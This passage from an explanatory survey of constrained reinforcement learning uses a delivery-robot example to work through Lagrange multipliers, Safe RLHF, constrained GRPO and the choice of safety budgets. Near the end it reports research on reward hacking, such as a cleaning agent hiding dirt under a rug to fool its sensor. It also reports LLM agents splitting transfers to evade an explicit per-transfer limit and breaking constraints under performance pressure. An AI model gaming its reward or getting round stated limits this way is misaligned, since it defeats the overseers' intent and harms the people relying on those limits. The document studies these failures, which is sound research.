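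These three papers from 2026 each propose a competing method, and researchers proposing a new method have a reason to look for settings at which the older ones fail. But the sensitivity is hard to dismiss, because it also follows from the update rule. If the owner measures damage in hundredths of a unit, $\lambda^*$ falls from 4 to 0.04, while each fast trip raises $\lambda$ by 75 instead of 0.75 when $\eta=1$. The new unit has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 10,000. A step size that works on one task may therefore fail on another where rewards and costs have different scales. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) cites this dependence on the size of costs as one reason two standard primal-dual methods are so sensitive to the learning rate. Stooke and colleagues had already tried to remove the dependence by making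 their method insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost.

*Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, warns, much as the robot example does, that a large starting multiplier or learning rate may lead to low reward and that small ones may lead to violations. Large steps can still work when the policy responds quickly. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the multiplier during operation, with a step size equal to the multiplier's cap. On most of its tasks, the average multiplier peaks within three episodes.

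### Simulated damage and real damage

Most of these violations happened in simulators, where they wasted only computing time. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the agent at first follows power demand closely but breaks its temperature limits, then comes within them as its multipliers rise. It ends with fewer and smaller violations than agents trained with fixed multipliers. That comparison of final policies is the relevant one when training in simulation, but in a working plant the early violations might be reason enough not to use the method.

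Ray and colleagues made this point when they introduced their benchmark. Researchers typically trained agents in simulation, where safety is a minor concern, but Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world because things like interactions between people and AI are hard to simulate. A benchmark that records violations during simulated training therefore tests algorithms for settings where those violations would do harm.

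Some multipliers already adapt on physical machines. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) trains robots with help from people and uses a multiplier to control how closely the robot's policy stays to the behaviour in its data. The average multiplier rises quickly above 1, when the policy and the data differ a lot, and later settles near 0.3. This constraint limits departures from earlier behaviour, not damage, so we can't use its training curves to estimate how much harm a robot would do while learning a damage limit.

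A designer can combine the two settings by learning the multiplier in simulation and continuing from there on the real robot. Suppose the simulator gives $\lambda^*=4$, but real fast deliveries earn 11, which makes the true value 5. With $\eta=1$, a robot that starts from 4 does about 1 unit of excess damage while it adjusts, compared with about 5 if it starts from zero. If the designer instead stops updating the multiplier and deploys the final simulated policy, nothing corrects for errors in the simulator. For example, a policy that goes fast on a quarter of trips does 0.25 units of damage per trip in the simulator, but 0.3 in reality if a real fast trip does 1.2 units.

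## Folding safety constraints into the training of language models

A language model can avoid doing harm by refusing every request, but then it helps no one. Developers who want a model to be both helpful and harmless therefore have much the same problem as the delivery robot's owner. They usually train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the response is the action.

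With a single reward model, raters have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves in every comparison. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge the two separately, then trained a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm within a set limit.

### From human judgements to a budget

Annotators first marked each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness.

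The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, which gives each response a score. The difference between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to the other. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model in the same way, with higher scores for more harmful responses. But rankings alone can't define a budget, because adding 5 to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the cost model on the safe and harmful labels, so that harmful responses get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

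Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Since this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, Safe RLHF limits the average cost over prompts and responses instead. The budget was 0 in the first of its three rounds of training and $-3$ in the other two. The paper describes this limit as a control on the probability of harmful responses, but it controls that probability only loosely, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Nine responses with a cost of $-4$ and one with a cost of 6 average exactly $-3$, so a model that gives a harmful answer a tenth of the time could meet the stricter budget. The average also depends on the mix of prompts, just as the best policy in a constrained MDP depends on the starting distribution.

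During training, the algorithm alternates between improving the language model on the weighted reward and updating the multiplier. With $\hat c_k$ as a moving average of the cost model's scores and $d$ as the budget, the update is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat c_k-d).$$

Updating the logarithm of $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ positive without a floor, and also makes larger multipliers change faster. For small steps, one unit of excess cost raises $\lambda$ by about $\alpha\lambda^2$, so a multiplier of 10 changes a hundred times as fast as a multiplier of 1. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that process images as well as text, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead.

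*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. The paper aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability.

### The divergence penalty removes the tie

RLHF normally also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constrained problem, in the form that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives for Safe RLHF, becomes

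$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi[c]\le d.$$

This extra term changes the answer to the question of which policy the weighted reward selects. For a fixed $\lambda$ and a prompt $x$, define the policy

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

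where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and averaging over the responses $y$ of any policy $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r-\lambda c]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\ln Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero for $\pi_\lambda$ and negative for any other policy, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the only maximiser.

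Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy goes fast on half its trips and $\beta=1$. The optimal policy's odds of a fast trip are then $e^{4-\lambda}$. The owner wants the robot to go fast on a quarter of its trips, which means odds of 1 to 3. The multiplier $\lambda$ must therefore be $4+\ln 3$, or about 5.1. At this value the policy she wants is the unique optimum, which no value of $\lambda$ achieved without the divergence penalty.

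With the divergence penalty, the multiplier also depends on the limit. It is about 6.2 for a limit of 0.1 and 1.8 for a limit of 0.9, whereas without the penalty it was 4 for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

A weak penalty removes the exact tie but leaves a near-tie, so a small error in the multiplier can greatly change the robot's behavior. With $\beta=1$, a multiplier that is 0.1 too low raises the share of fast trips only from 25% to 27%. With $\beta=0.01$, the right multiplier is about 4.01, and setting it 0.1 too low makes the robot go fast on almost every trip.

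The divergence penalty also changes which policy is best. This change doesn't appear with two speeds, because only one policy does exactly 0.25 damage per trip. It appears when we add the medium speed from earlier, which earns 6.5 and does 0.2 damage, and use a reference policy that chooses all three speeds equally often. The regularised optimum is then to go fast on 19% of trips, at medium speed on 31% and slow on 50%. This meets the limit but earns about 6.91, while mixing only fast and slow trips would earn 7.

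Safe RLHF differs slightly from this formula. Dai and colleagues put half of the divergence penalty into the reward and half into the cost, then divide the weighted total by $1+\lambda$. This is equivalent to maximising $r-\lambda c$ with a penalty coefficient of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, so a higher multiplier also keeps the model closer to its reference. For the robot with $\beta=1$, the multiplier would have to be about 10.1, and no multiplier could bring fast trips below 12%. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in their experiments, that floor would be much lower.

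### Why this isn't an ordinary reward

As shown earlier, no reward on the robot's original state and actions can make a randomised policy the only optimum. The divergence penalty can, because it depends on the policy as well as the action. At the optimum, the robot goes fast half as often as its reference, so the penalty adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the value of each fast trip. It subtracts $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41, from each slow trip, which makes both worth about 5.59. If the designer fixed these two adjustments and used them as an ordinary reward, every policy would again be equally good. The bonus keeps the robot going fast on a quarter of its trips only because it shrinks when the robot goes fast more often.

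The agent still maximises a single number assigned to each policy, but Sutton's hypothesis is about the expected sum of a reward that the agent receives. The divergence isn't such a sum for any fixed reward. It belongs with the convex goals that Zahavy and colleagues studied, where the reward has to change as the policy does.

The penalty does not rank policies correctly either. At $\lambda=4+\ln 3$, a robot that goes fast on 35% of trips scores higher than one that goes fast on 15%, even though only the second stays within the limit.

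### Computing the multiplier before training

Because the best response to each multiplier has a formula, so does the dual function:

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[\ln Z_\lambda(x)\big]+\lambda d.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the reference model, the two scores and the budget. A developer can therefore sample responses from the reference model, score them, find the $\lambda^*$ that minimises $g$, and then train the language model once on $r-\lambda^*c$. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) develops this two-stage approach. Assuming that some policy is strictly feasible, it proves that the constrained problem reduces to an unconstrained one at the optimal multiplier, and that the dual function is smooth and curves upward near its minimum. The divergence penalty removes the kind of sharp corner that the robot's dual function had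 at $\lambda=4$.

The robot's owner could therefore calculate the value 5.1 from a log of reference trips, without letting the robot do extra damage while a multiplier adapts. The estimate is harder for language models. With $\beta=0.1$, increasing a response's weighted reward by 1 multiplies its contribution to $Z_\lambda$ by about 22,000, so a few rare responses can dominate the average, and a modest sample may miss them.

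The proof also ranges over all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them, and training may stop before it reaches the best one it can represent. Paternain and colleagues' result for rich enough networks suggests that the loss in optimal value can be small, but it doesn't imply that the trained model equals $\pi_\lambda$. If training stops while the robot still goes fast on 35% of its trips, a multiplier updated from measured damage would keep rising, but one computed in advance would stay at 5.1.

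*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model's weights frozen and trades off reward against cost when the model generates its response. By contrast, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps adjusting the multipliers and uses optimistic updates to make the final policy converge. The divergence penalty also damps the oscillation between policy and multiplier. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, argues that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or enforce constraints weakly. His alternative maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, using closed-form updates.

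Whichever method a developer uses, the budget applies to responses sampled in a particular way. If the robot always takes its most likely action, it goes slow on every trip, as before. Doubling the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities, makes it go fast on about 37% of trips. Dai and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2 during training, but in one evaluation they had the model choose the most likely next piece of text at every step.

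### What the Safe RLHF experiments measured

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to about half of their evaluation prompts. They ran the whole pipeline three times, collecting new judgements and training new reward and cost models each time. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set.

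On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In head-to-head comparisons judged by humans, the final model scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

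These large improvements reflect three rounds of new data and adversarial prompts as well as the multiplier. The comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on $r-\nu c$ with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and GPT-4 compared each with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still improved on Alpaca-7B less than Safe RLHF did.

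If the multiplier settles at some value, the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ implies that a fixed weight of the same size, with a matching divergence penalty, has the same optimal policy. An adaptive multiplier that settles therefore can't reach a better optimum than the best fixed weight. Its advantage in this comparison could come from the path training takes, from how Safe RLHF scales the divergence penalty, or from the gaps between the seven fixed weights. A weight of 1.5 or 3 might have done as well, though a developer would still have to find it. Human raters didn't judge this comparison.

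Another experiment supports judging helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model trained with Safe RLHF. These results fit Vamplew and colleagues' practical case for keeping objectives separate.

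### Using constraints to stop at the right reward

A constraint can also protect against the reward model's errors. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so training a language model to score ever higher on it eventually makes the responses worse, for example too wordy. This is called overoptimization. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) studies it with two rewards at once.

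Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As either reward rose, a separate evaluation score first improved and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, they fitted a surface to the evaluation scores to find the best pair of proxy points, and used that pair as thresholds.

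Moskovitz and colleagues' best method minimises divergence from the original model subject to each reward being equal to its threshold. Its multipliers can be negative, so it lowers a reward that rises above its threshold. A version with minimum thresholds came a close second, and both beat ordinary RLHF with fixed weights. The comparison was fairer than most because they chose the fixed weights as the best from ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The constrained method also remained more stable when they trained for three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the benefit depends on knowing the proxy points fairly accurately.

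The evaluation score was an average of automatic measures of wording and diversity, with no human raters. Finding the thresholds required access to that score, so in a real application the developer would need some human ratings during training.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses this approach as a baseline with a single learned reward model. With one reward, minimising divergence with a multiplier $\xi$ on the reward gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\xi r)$, which is the optimum of ordinary RLHF with $\beta=1/\xi$. The constraint therefore sets the strength of the usual divergence penalty and adds no new policies. With two rewards, the multipliers also determine their relative weight.

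### Normalising before or after combining

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training language models without a separate network to estimate expected reward. For each prompt, the model writes several responses. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours that response.

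A developer who has both a reward and a cost can combine them using the multiplier and then standardise the total, or standardise each separately and then combine them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order makes a considerable difference. The table gives the advantage of a fast trip when the robot's group contains two fast trips and two slow ones.

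| Multiplier | Combine, then standardise | Standardise, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3.9 | 1 | $-2.9$ |
| 4.1 | $-1$ | $-3.1$ |

If the algorithm combines reward and damage before standardising them, the update changes direction at a multiplier of 4, the true exchange rate between damage and deliveries. But the update is as strong at 3.9 as at 0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. If the algorithm standardises first, the strength of the update varies smoothly with the multiplier, but the direction changes at 1, because the multiplier now weighs one standard deviation of damage against one standard deviation of reward.

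Combining the reward and penalty before standardising can also give a tiny weight the same effect as a huge one. If four responses earn the same reward and one of them breaks a rule, that response gets an advantage of $-1.73$ whether the weight on the rule is 0.01 or 100. With separate standardisation, its advantage is $-1.73$ times the weight.

Girgis and colleagues argue that, because of the shared denominator, changing one multiplier also changes the weight of the reward relative to the other constraints. Within a single group, dividing every term by the same number leaves their relative weights unchanged, but these weights can shift when training averages over many groups, because the multiplier changes how much each group counts.

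They conclude that standardising first preserves the intended role of the multipliers, but acknowledge that it doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. I think the second point deserves more weight than they give it. In a group of 16 responses, standardising first penalises a violation about twice as heavily when it is the only one as when half the responses break the rule, so the penalty for a violation isn't fixed.

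Changing the weight on damage relative to reward can also waste the damage allowance. Suppose the robot has two equally common routes, and going fast gains 4 on one and 40 on the other, with 1 unit of damage on either. If damage may average at most 0.25 per trip, the robot does best by going fast on half its trips along the valuable route and never on the other, for an average gain of 10 per trip. Separate standardisation makes the two gains look identical. If the robot starts with the same behaviour on both routes, it then goes fast on a quarter of its trips along each and gains an average of only 5.5. It still meets the limit because the multiplier responds to the actual damage, whatever units the policy update uses.

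### Constrained training for driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues found that standardising first worked better. Their first test used an agent that had to cross a grid containing lava while keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. Combining first drove violations almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even with small multipliers. Standardising first let violations rise towards the limit and made training more stable over five runs. In a separate test with fixed weights, a weight of only 0.01 on lava removed nearly all visits to it when the algorithm combined first, as the example with four responses would suggest.

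They then trained a vision-language model with three billion parameters to plan routes for a simulated car. The constraints required it to avoid collisions that were its fault, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction 99% of the time. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and any serious violation reduces it to 0 for that scene.

| Training method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
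|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, combine first | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal fixed weights, standardise first | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Informed fixed weights, combine first | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Informed fixed weights, standardise first | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Learned multipliers, combine first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Learned multipliers, standardise first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
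| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Both fixed weightings made the model worse than it was before this training, while learned multipliers mostly improved it. The experiment tested only these two fixed weightings, one of them chosen from the initial model's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out that another would work well. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a separate network to estimate expected reward and cost, did best on the synthetic scenes.

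None of the methods met all the limits on these test scenes. With learned multipliers and separate standardisation, the car left the drivable area in 7.2% of real scenes, about seven times as often as the limit allowed. A simulator calculated all these scores.

The last experiment used school arithmetic problems. The objective was to give short answers, subject to minimum rates of correct answers and proper formatting. Software could check all of this, so the experiment again needed no human raters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test problems.

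| Model size (parameters) | Required | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Learned multipliers, combine first | Learned multipliers, standardise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 71.2 |
| 3 billion | 90 | 64.2 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 80.2 |
| 7 billion | 95 | 89.1 | 76.8 | 73.1 | 88.7 |

GDPO standardises its signals separately but doesn't learn multipliers to meet a threshold. With the largest model, its answers averaged 127 tokens (word fragments), against 257 for the constrained method with separate standardisation, and far more of them were wrong. Girgis and colleagues included correctness as a constraint to prevent this trade of accuracy for brevity. They report that the models met the required rates on the training problems, but every figure in the table is below its requirement.

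## Judging what a solved constrained problem settles about safety

Suppose the delivery robot's training has converged, the optimal multiplier is 4, and the robot goes fast on exactly a quarter of its trips, so its owner has everything she asked for. This solution is right only for the reward, damage measure, limit and environment used in training. Any of these may have been wrong from the start or can change later. Some of the resulting dangers arise only because a weight has replaced the limit, while others would remain however she enforced the limit.

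### The multiplier as a price

At $\lambda=4$, the robot gains from doing a unit of damage whenever that adds more than 4 to its earnings. Suppose customers start paying more for speed, so that a fast trip earns 12. The optimal multiplier rises to 6, but the optimal policy stays the same. If the designer retrains the robot with the old multiplier, a fast trip scores $12-4=8$ and a slow one 6, so the robot goes fast on every trip and does four times the permitted damage. If the designer leaves the trained policy alone, the robot still goes fast on a quarter of its trips and earns 7.5 per trip on average, the most it can earn within the limit.

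The table shows the different effects of other changes on average damage per trip, which has a limit of 0.25. The last column gives long-run averages when the multiplier keeps responding to measured damage.

| What changes | Policy stays frozen | Retrained with $\lambda=4$ | Multiplier keeps adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast trip earns 12 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A fast trip does 0.5 damage | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
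| A fast trip does 2 damage | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the owner fits softer bumpers that halve the damage from a fast trip. A robot retrained with the old weight on damage then goes fast every time, and total damage doubles. In the last row, the frozen policy breaks the limit instead, while the retrained robot becomes more cautious than it needs to be. So neither a fixed policy nor a fixed weight behaves like a limit when conditions change.

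A divergence penalty, as in language-model training, makes the jump smaller but doesn't prevent it. With $\beta=1$ and the multiplier of about 5.1 that held fast trips to 25%, the same reward increase raises their share to 71%. A larger multiplier only raises the reward above which the robot goes fast. At $\lambda=100$, it does so as soon as a fast trip earns more than 106.

Whether this is a failure depends on where the 4 came from. If the owner pays 4 in repairs for each unit of damage, she should want every trip to be fast once a fast trip earns 12, because she clears 8 instead of 6. If she calculated the 4 from her limit, it was right only for the old conditions. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, advise designers to ask, before choosing a method, whether the quantity is a preference or a requirement. They think penalties suit preferences, and they concede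 that a hard constraint can separate acceptable from unacceptable outcomes more sharply than the problem warrants.

### What a limit keeps that a weight loses

Ramirez and colleagues object to using fixed weights for requirements partly on grounds of accountability. "Average damage is at most 0.25" is a true or false claim about the robot that other people can check and argue about, and anyone who relaxes it to 0.4 visibly changes the problem. A designer who lowers $\lambda$ from 4.1 to 3.9 turns a robot that always goes slow into one that always goes fast, but the change looks like routine tuning. Someone can still measure the damage afterwards, but there is no stated level to compare it with. The earlier calculation also showed that, for the two-speed robot, nobody could work out the level from the weight.

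They also argue that weights are harder to set, and test this on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to at least 75%. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adapting multiplier, and 15 of them reached the target. The adapting multiplier gave 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight that met the requirement.

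They admit that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable weight. The result also may not hold in reinforcement learning, where the studies of PID control and learning rates found much greater sensitivity. Their distinction between two kinds of mistake still applies there. A bad step size leads to a poor solution to the owner's problem, while a bad weight changes which problem is solved.

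A designer can keep the limit inside the objective by penalizing only the expected cost above it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* does this by multiplying the excess by a fixed factor. With a factor of 20, the robot's best policy is to go fast on a quarter of its trips as long as a fast trip's reward exceeds a slow trip's by less than 20. Raising the fast trip's reward to 12 therefore does not change the best policy. The paper calls harmlessness under this penalty "non-negotiable", which is an overstatement, because the best policy would exceed the limit if a fast trip's reward were 27.

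### Putting safety strictly first

Strict priority sets no exchange rate between damage and reward. Under a lexicographic rule, the robot first minimises damage and uses reward only to choose among the policies that do the least damage. The two-speed robot therefore always goes slow, whether a fast trip earns 12 or 12,000.

Vamplew and colleagues are right that no scalar can represent this ordering of policies, but a weight can still select the same policy. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so any that does more than the minimum damage exceeds that minimum by at least some fixed amount. Because rewards are also bounded, a large enough $\lambda$ outweighs anything the robot could gain. If no fast trip earns more than 12, a multiplier above 6 rules them all out. This requires the bound to be correct and the actions to be discrete, since no finite penalty brought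 the speed dial down to zero.

Strict priority has a serious defect of its own. If one route earns 6 and does 0.0500 damage per trip, and another earns 9 and does 0.0501, the robot must take the first, however small the difference in damage and however much more the second would earn. When damage is an estimate, exact ties almost never happen, so nearly every choice would depend on noise in the estimate, and deliveries would hardly matter. If the robot can stay at the depot and every trip does some damage, it never leaves. A budget avoids this by giving damage priority only until it falls to a stated level, which somebody then has to justify.

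### Harms that the cost doesn't count

All of these rules act on measured cost. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to trade off an animal's safety against product damage. They propose that the system shut down or hand the decision to a person when it is too uncertain about the right trade-off. This requires the system to recognise that the situation is new. If the cost function counts only injuries to people, a parrot flying into the machinery adds no measured cost, so the multiplier does not respond to it.

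The reward can also be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a reward that fails to capture what its designers wanted. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small test of how a constraint might correct this. A cleaning robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor gives the same score for both. An agent trained for 500 episodes on the sensor's score alone covered two patches and delivered none to the bin.

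Osei then added a cost of 1 for each patch covered and 1 for dirt still in the robot's hands at the end, with a fixed multiplier of 2. After 800 episodes, this second agent covered nothing and delivered two patches, although it ended the run carrying a third. It had also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version where new experience overwrote the demonstrations, performance fell back towards the first agent's. The improvement therefore can't come from the penalty alone.

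The most useful part of the paper is an identity. In every episode, the gain in the sensor's score equals the number of patches delivered plus the cost. (For the first agent the published numbers don't quite agree, since a final score of 23 implies a gain of 3 but the check of the identity uses 2.) If we leave out discounting and a term that guides exploration, the agent's total reward is

$$\text{sensor gain}-\lambda\cdot\text{cost}=\text{deliveries}-(\lambda-1)\cdot\text{cost}.$$

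At $\lambda=1$ this equals the true objective. A fixed weight is enough here because the cost measures the whole gap between the sensor's score and real cleaning. Osei also shows that if a hard rule caps each episode's cost at $K$, deliveries are at least the sensor gain minus $K$ in every episode.

Both results require the list of exploits to be complete. Suppose the robot finds a corner that the sensor can't see and pushes dirt into it. That raises the score by 1, incurs no penalty and cleans nothing. The agent gets the same reward as for a real delivery, whatever the multiplier, and the guarantee for the hard rule fails too. Osei could write a complete list because the environment had one fixed layout and six actions.

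The language-model agents in the following tests were given limits in words and were not trained on a cost for breaking them. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models a banking tool, a limit of \$1,000 per transfer and an explicit ban on splitting transfers to get around it. Over 1,500 test runs, the rate of attempted or completed violations with the tool ranged from zero to 85%, depending on the type of request. In one illustrative case, a model without the tool refused to send \$2,000, but with the tool it made two transfers of \$1,000. A cost function that penalized only transfers above \$1,000 would assign no cost to either transfer.

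*EAIR* (2026) found the same weakness where several agents shared a cap on payments. Ten models each ran six episodes, and 48 of the 60 episodes exceeded the cap. In 47 of those, each payment was permitted and only the total from several agents was too high. Stronger pressure to meet performance targets raised the share of episodes with this kind of violation from 70% to 87%, while success at the service target stayed at 7.3%. The pressure combined new wording, consequences on a dashboard and warnings from a manager, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models under similar pressure across 40 scenarios. The models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0% to 62.8% of cases, and most of them did so in at least a quarter.

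These experiments suggest that a limit on each action is a poor substitute for a limit on the total, and that agents can exceed the total limit without anyone attacking them. They don't show how often a model would find such loopholes after training with a multiplier.

### Costs that are too rare to learn

Even a complete cost function doesn't help if the learner mispredicts the costs. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example in which a policy trains on a learned model's predictions while real costs update the multiplier. Suppose the robot's fast trips caused no accidents in the data, so the model predicts zero damage at both speeds. A fast trip then scores 10 and a slow one 6, whatever the multiplier. With $\eta=1$, real damage raises $\lambda$ by 0.75 per trip, so $\lambda$ reaches 750 after 1,000 trips, and the robot still goes fast every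 time.

A model that merely underestimates damage is much less dangerous in this set-up. If it predicts 0.1 for a fast trip instead of 1, the two speeds tie at $\lambda=40$, and the multiplier rises until real damage averages 0.25. Feedback from real costs can correct the scale of a prediction, but it can't show which action to avoid when the predictions are equal. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) treats underestimated costs as a cause of violations. Its method adds a cost based on a memory of earlier experience. On Safety Gym, the method reduced violations while earning about as much reward as the baselines, or more.

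Testing the finished policy has a similar problem. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an expected cost is an average over infinitely many runs, so its experiments can only estimate it from a finite sample. The robot's fast trips do 100 units of damage once in a hundred. If it always goes fast, it does four times the permitted damage on average, yet it has a 37% chance of completing 100 test trips without an accident. The owner would need about 1,200 trips without an accident to conclude with 95% confidence that average damage is within 0.25, because a robot exactly at that limit has a 5% chance of producing such a record. If the accidents were a hundred times rarer and a hundred times worse, she would need about 120,000 trips.

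### Choosing the budget

Someone also has to decide that 0.25 is the right number. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier researchers who trained an agent without constraints to find the typical range of costs, then chose their limits from that range. This is a reasonable way to set up a benchmark, but using it to choose a safety level would make the standard depend on how unsafely the unconstrained agent happened to behave.

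Roy and colleagues propose stating budgets as rates of events instead. In a video-game setting, their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. Each cost is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, so its average is a frequency that a person can state directly.

The comparison with fixed weights used seven penalties for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the marker was the only requirement, every penalty worked. With the marker and lava requirements together, 2 of 49 combinations met both and also did well at reaching the goal. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer grid might have found one that worked, but testing each combination took a full training run.

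This is good evidence that budgets are easier to state than weights, but weaker evidence that budgets are enough. When Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements at once with adapting multipliers, the agent learned to respect all five but completely failed to reach the goal. They fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent succeed in 99% of episodes, and letting that requirement's multiplier strengthen the main reward. Event rates are also easy to state partly because they leave out severity, so brushing the edge of the lava counts the same as falling into the middle.

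Sometimes nobody can state the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) considers the case where the cost function and the threshold are both unknown and the algorithm has to learn them. The threshold is then also an estimate, so a policy's meeting it is weaker evidence of safety than if someone had set the threshold independently.

The multiplier can help an owner reconsider her damage budget. When a fast trip starts to earn 12, $\lambda^*$ rises to 6, so she now gives up deliveries worth 6 for each unit of damage she prevents. She may legitimately decide that this is too much and raise the limit, but that decision should be hers. If the robot is retrained with the old multiplier, it can exceed the limit without her having agreed to raise it.

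### Budgets that no policy can meet

Suppose every slow trip does 0.1 damage, the robot can't stay at the depot, and the owner sets a limit of 0.05. With $\eta=1$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ starting at zero, the robot makes five fast trips and then only slow ones. Each slow trip still exceeds the limit by 0.05, so $\lambda$ keeps rising and reaches 54.5 after 1,000 trips, although the robot's behaviour hasn't changed since the sixth.

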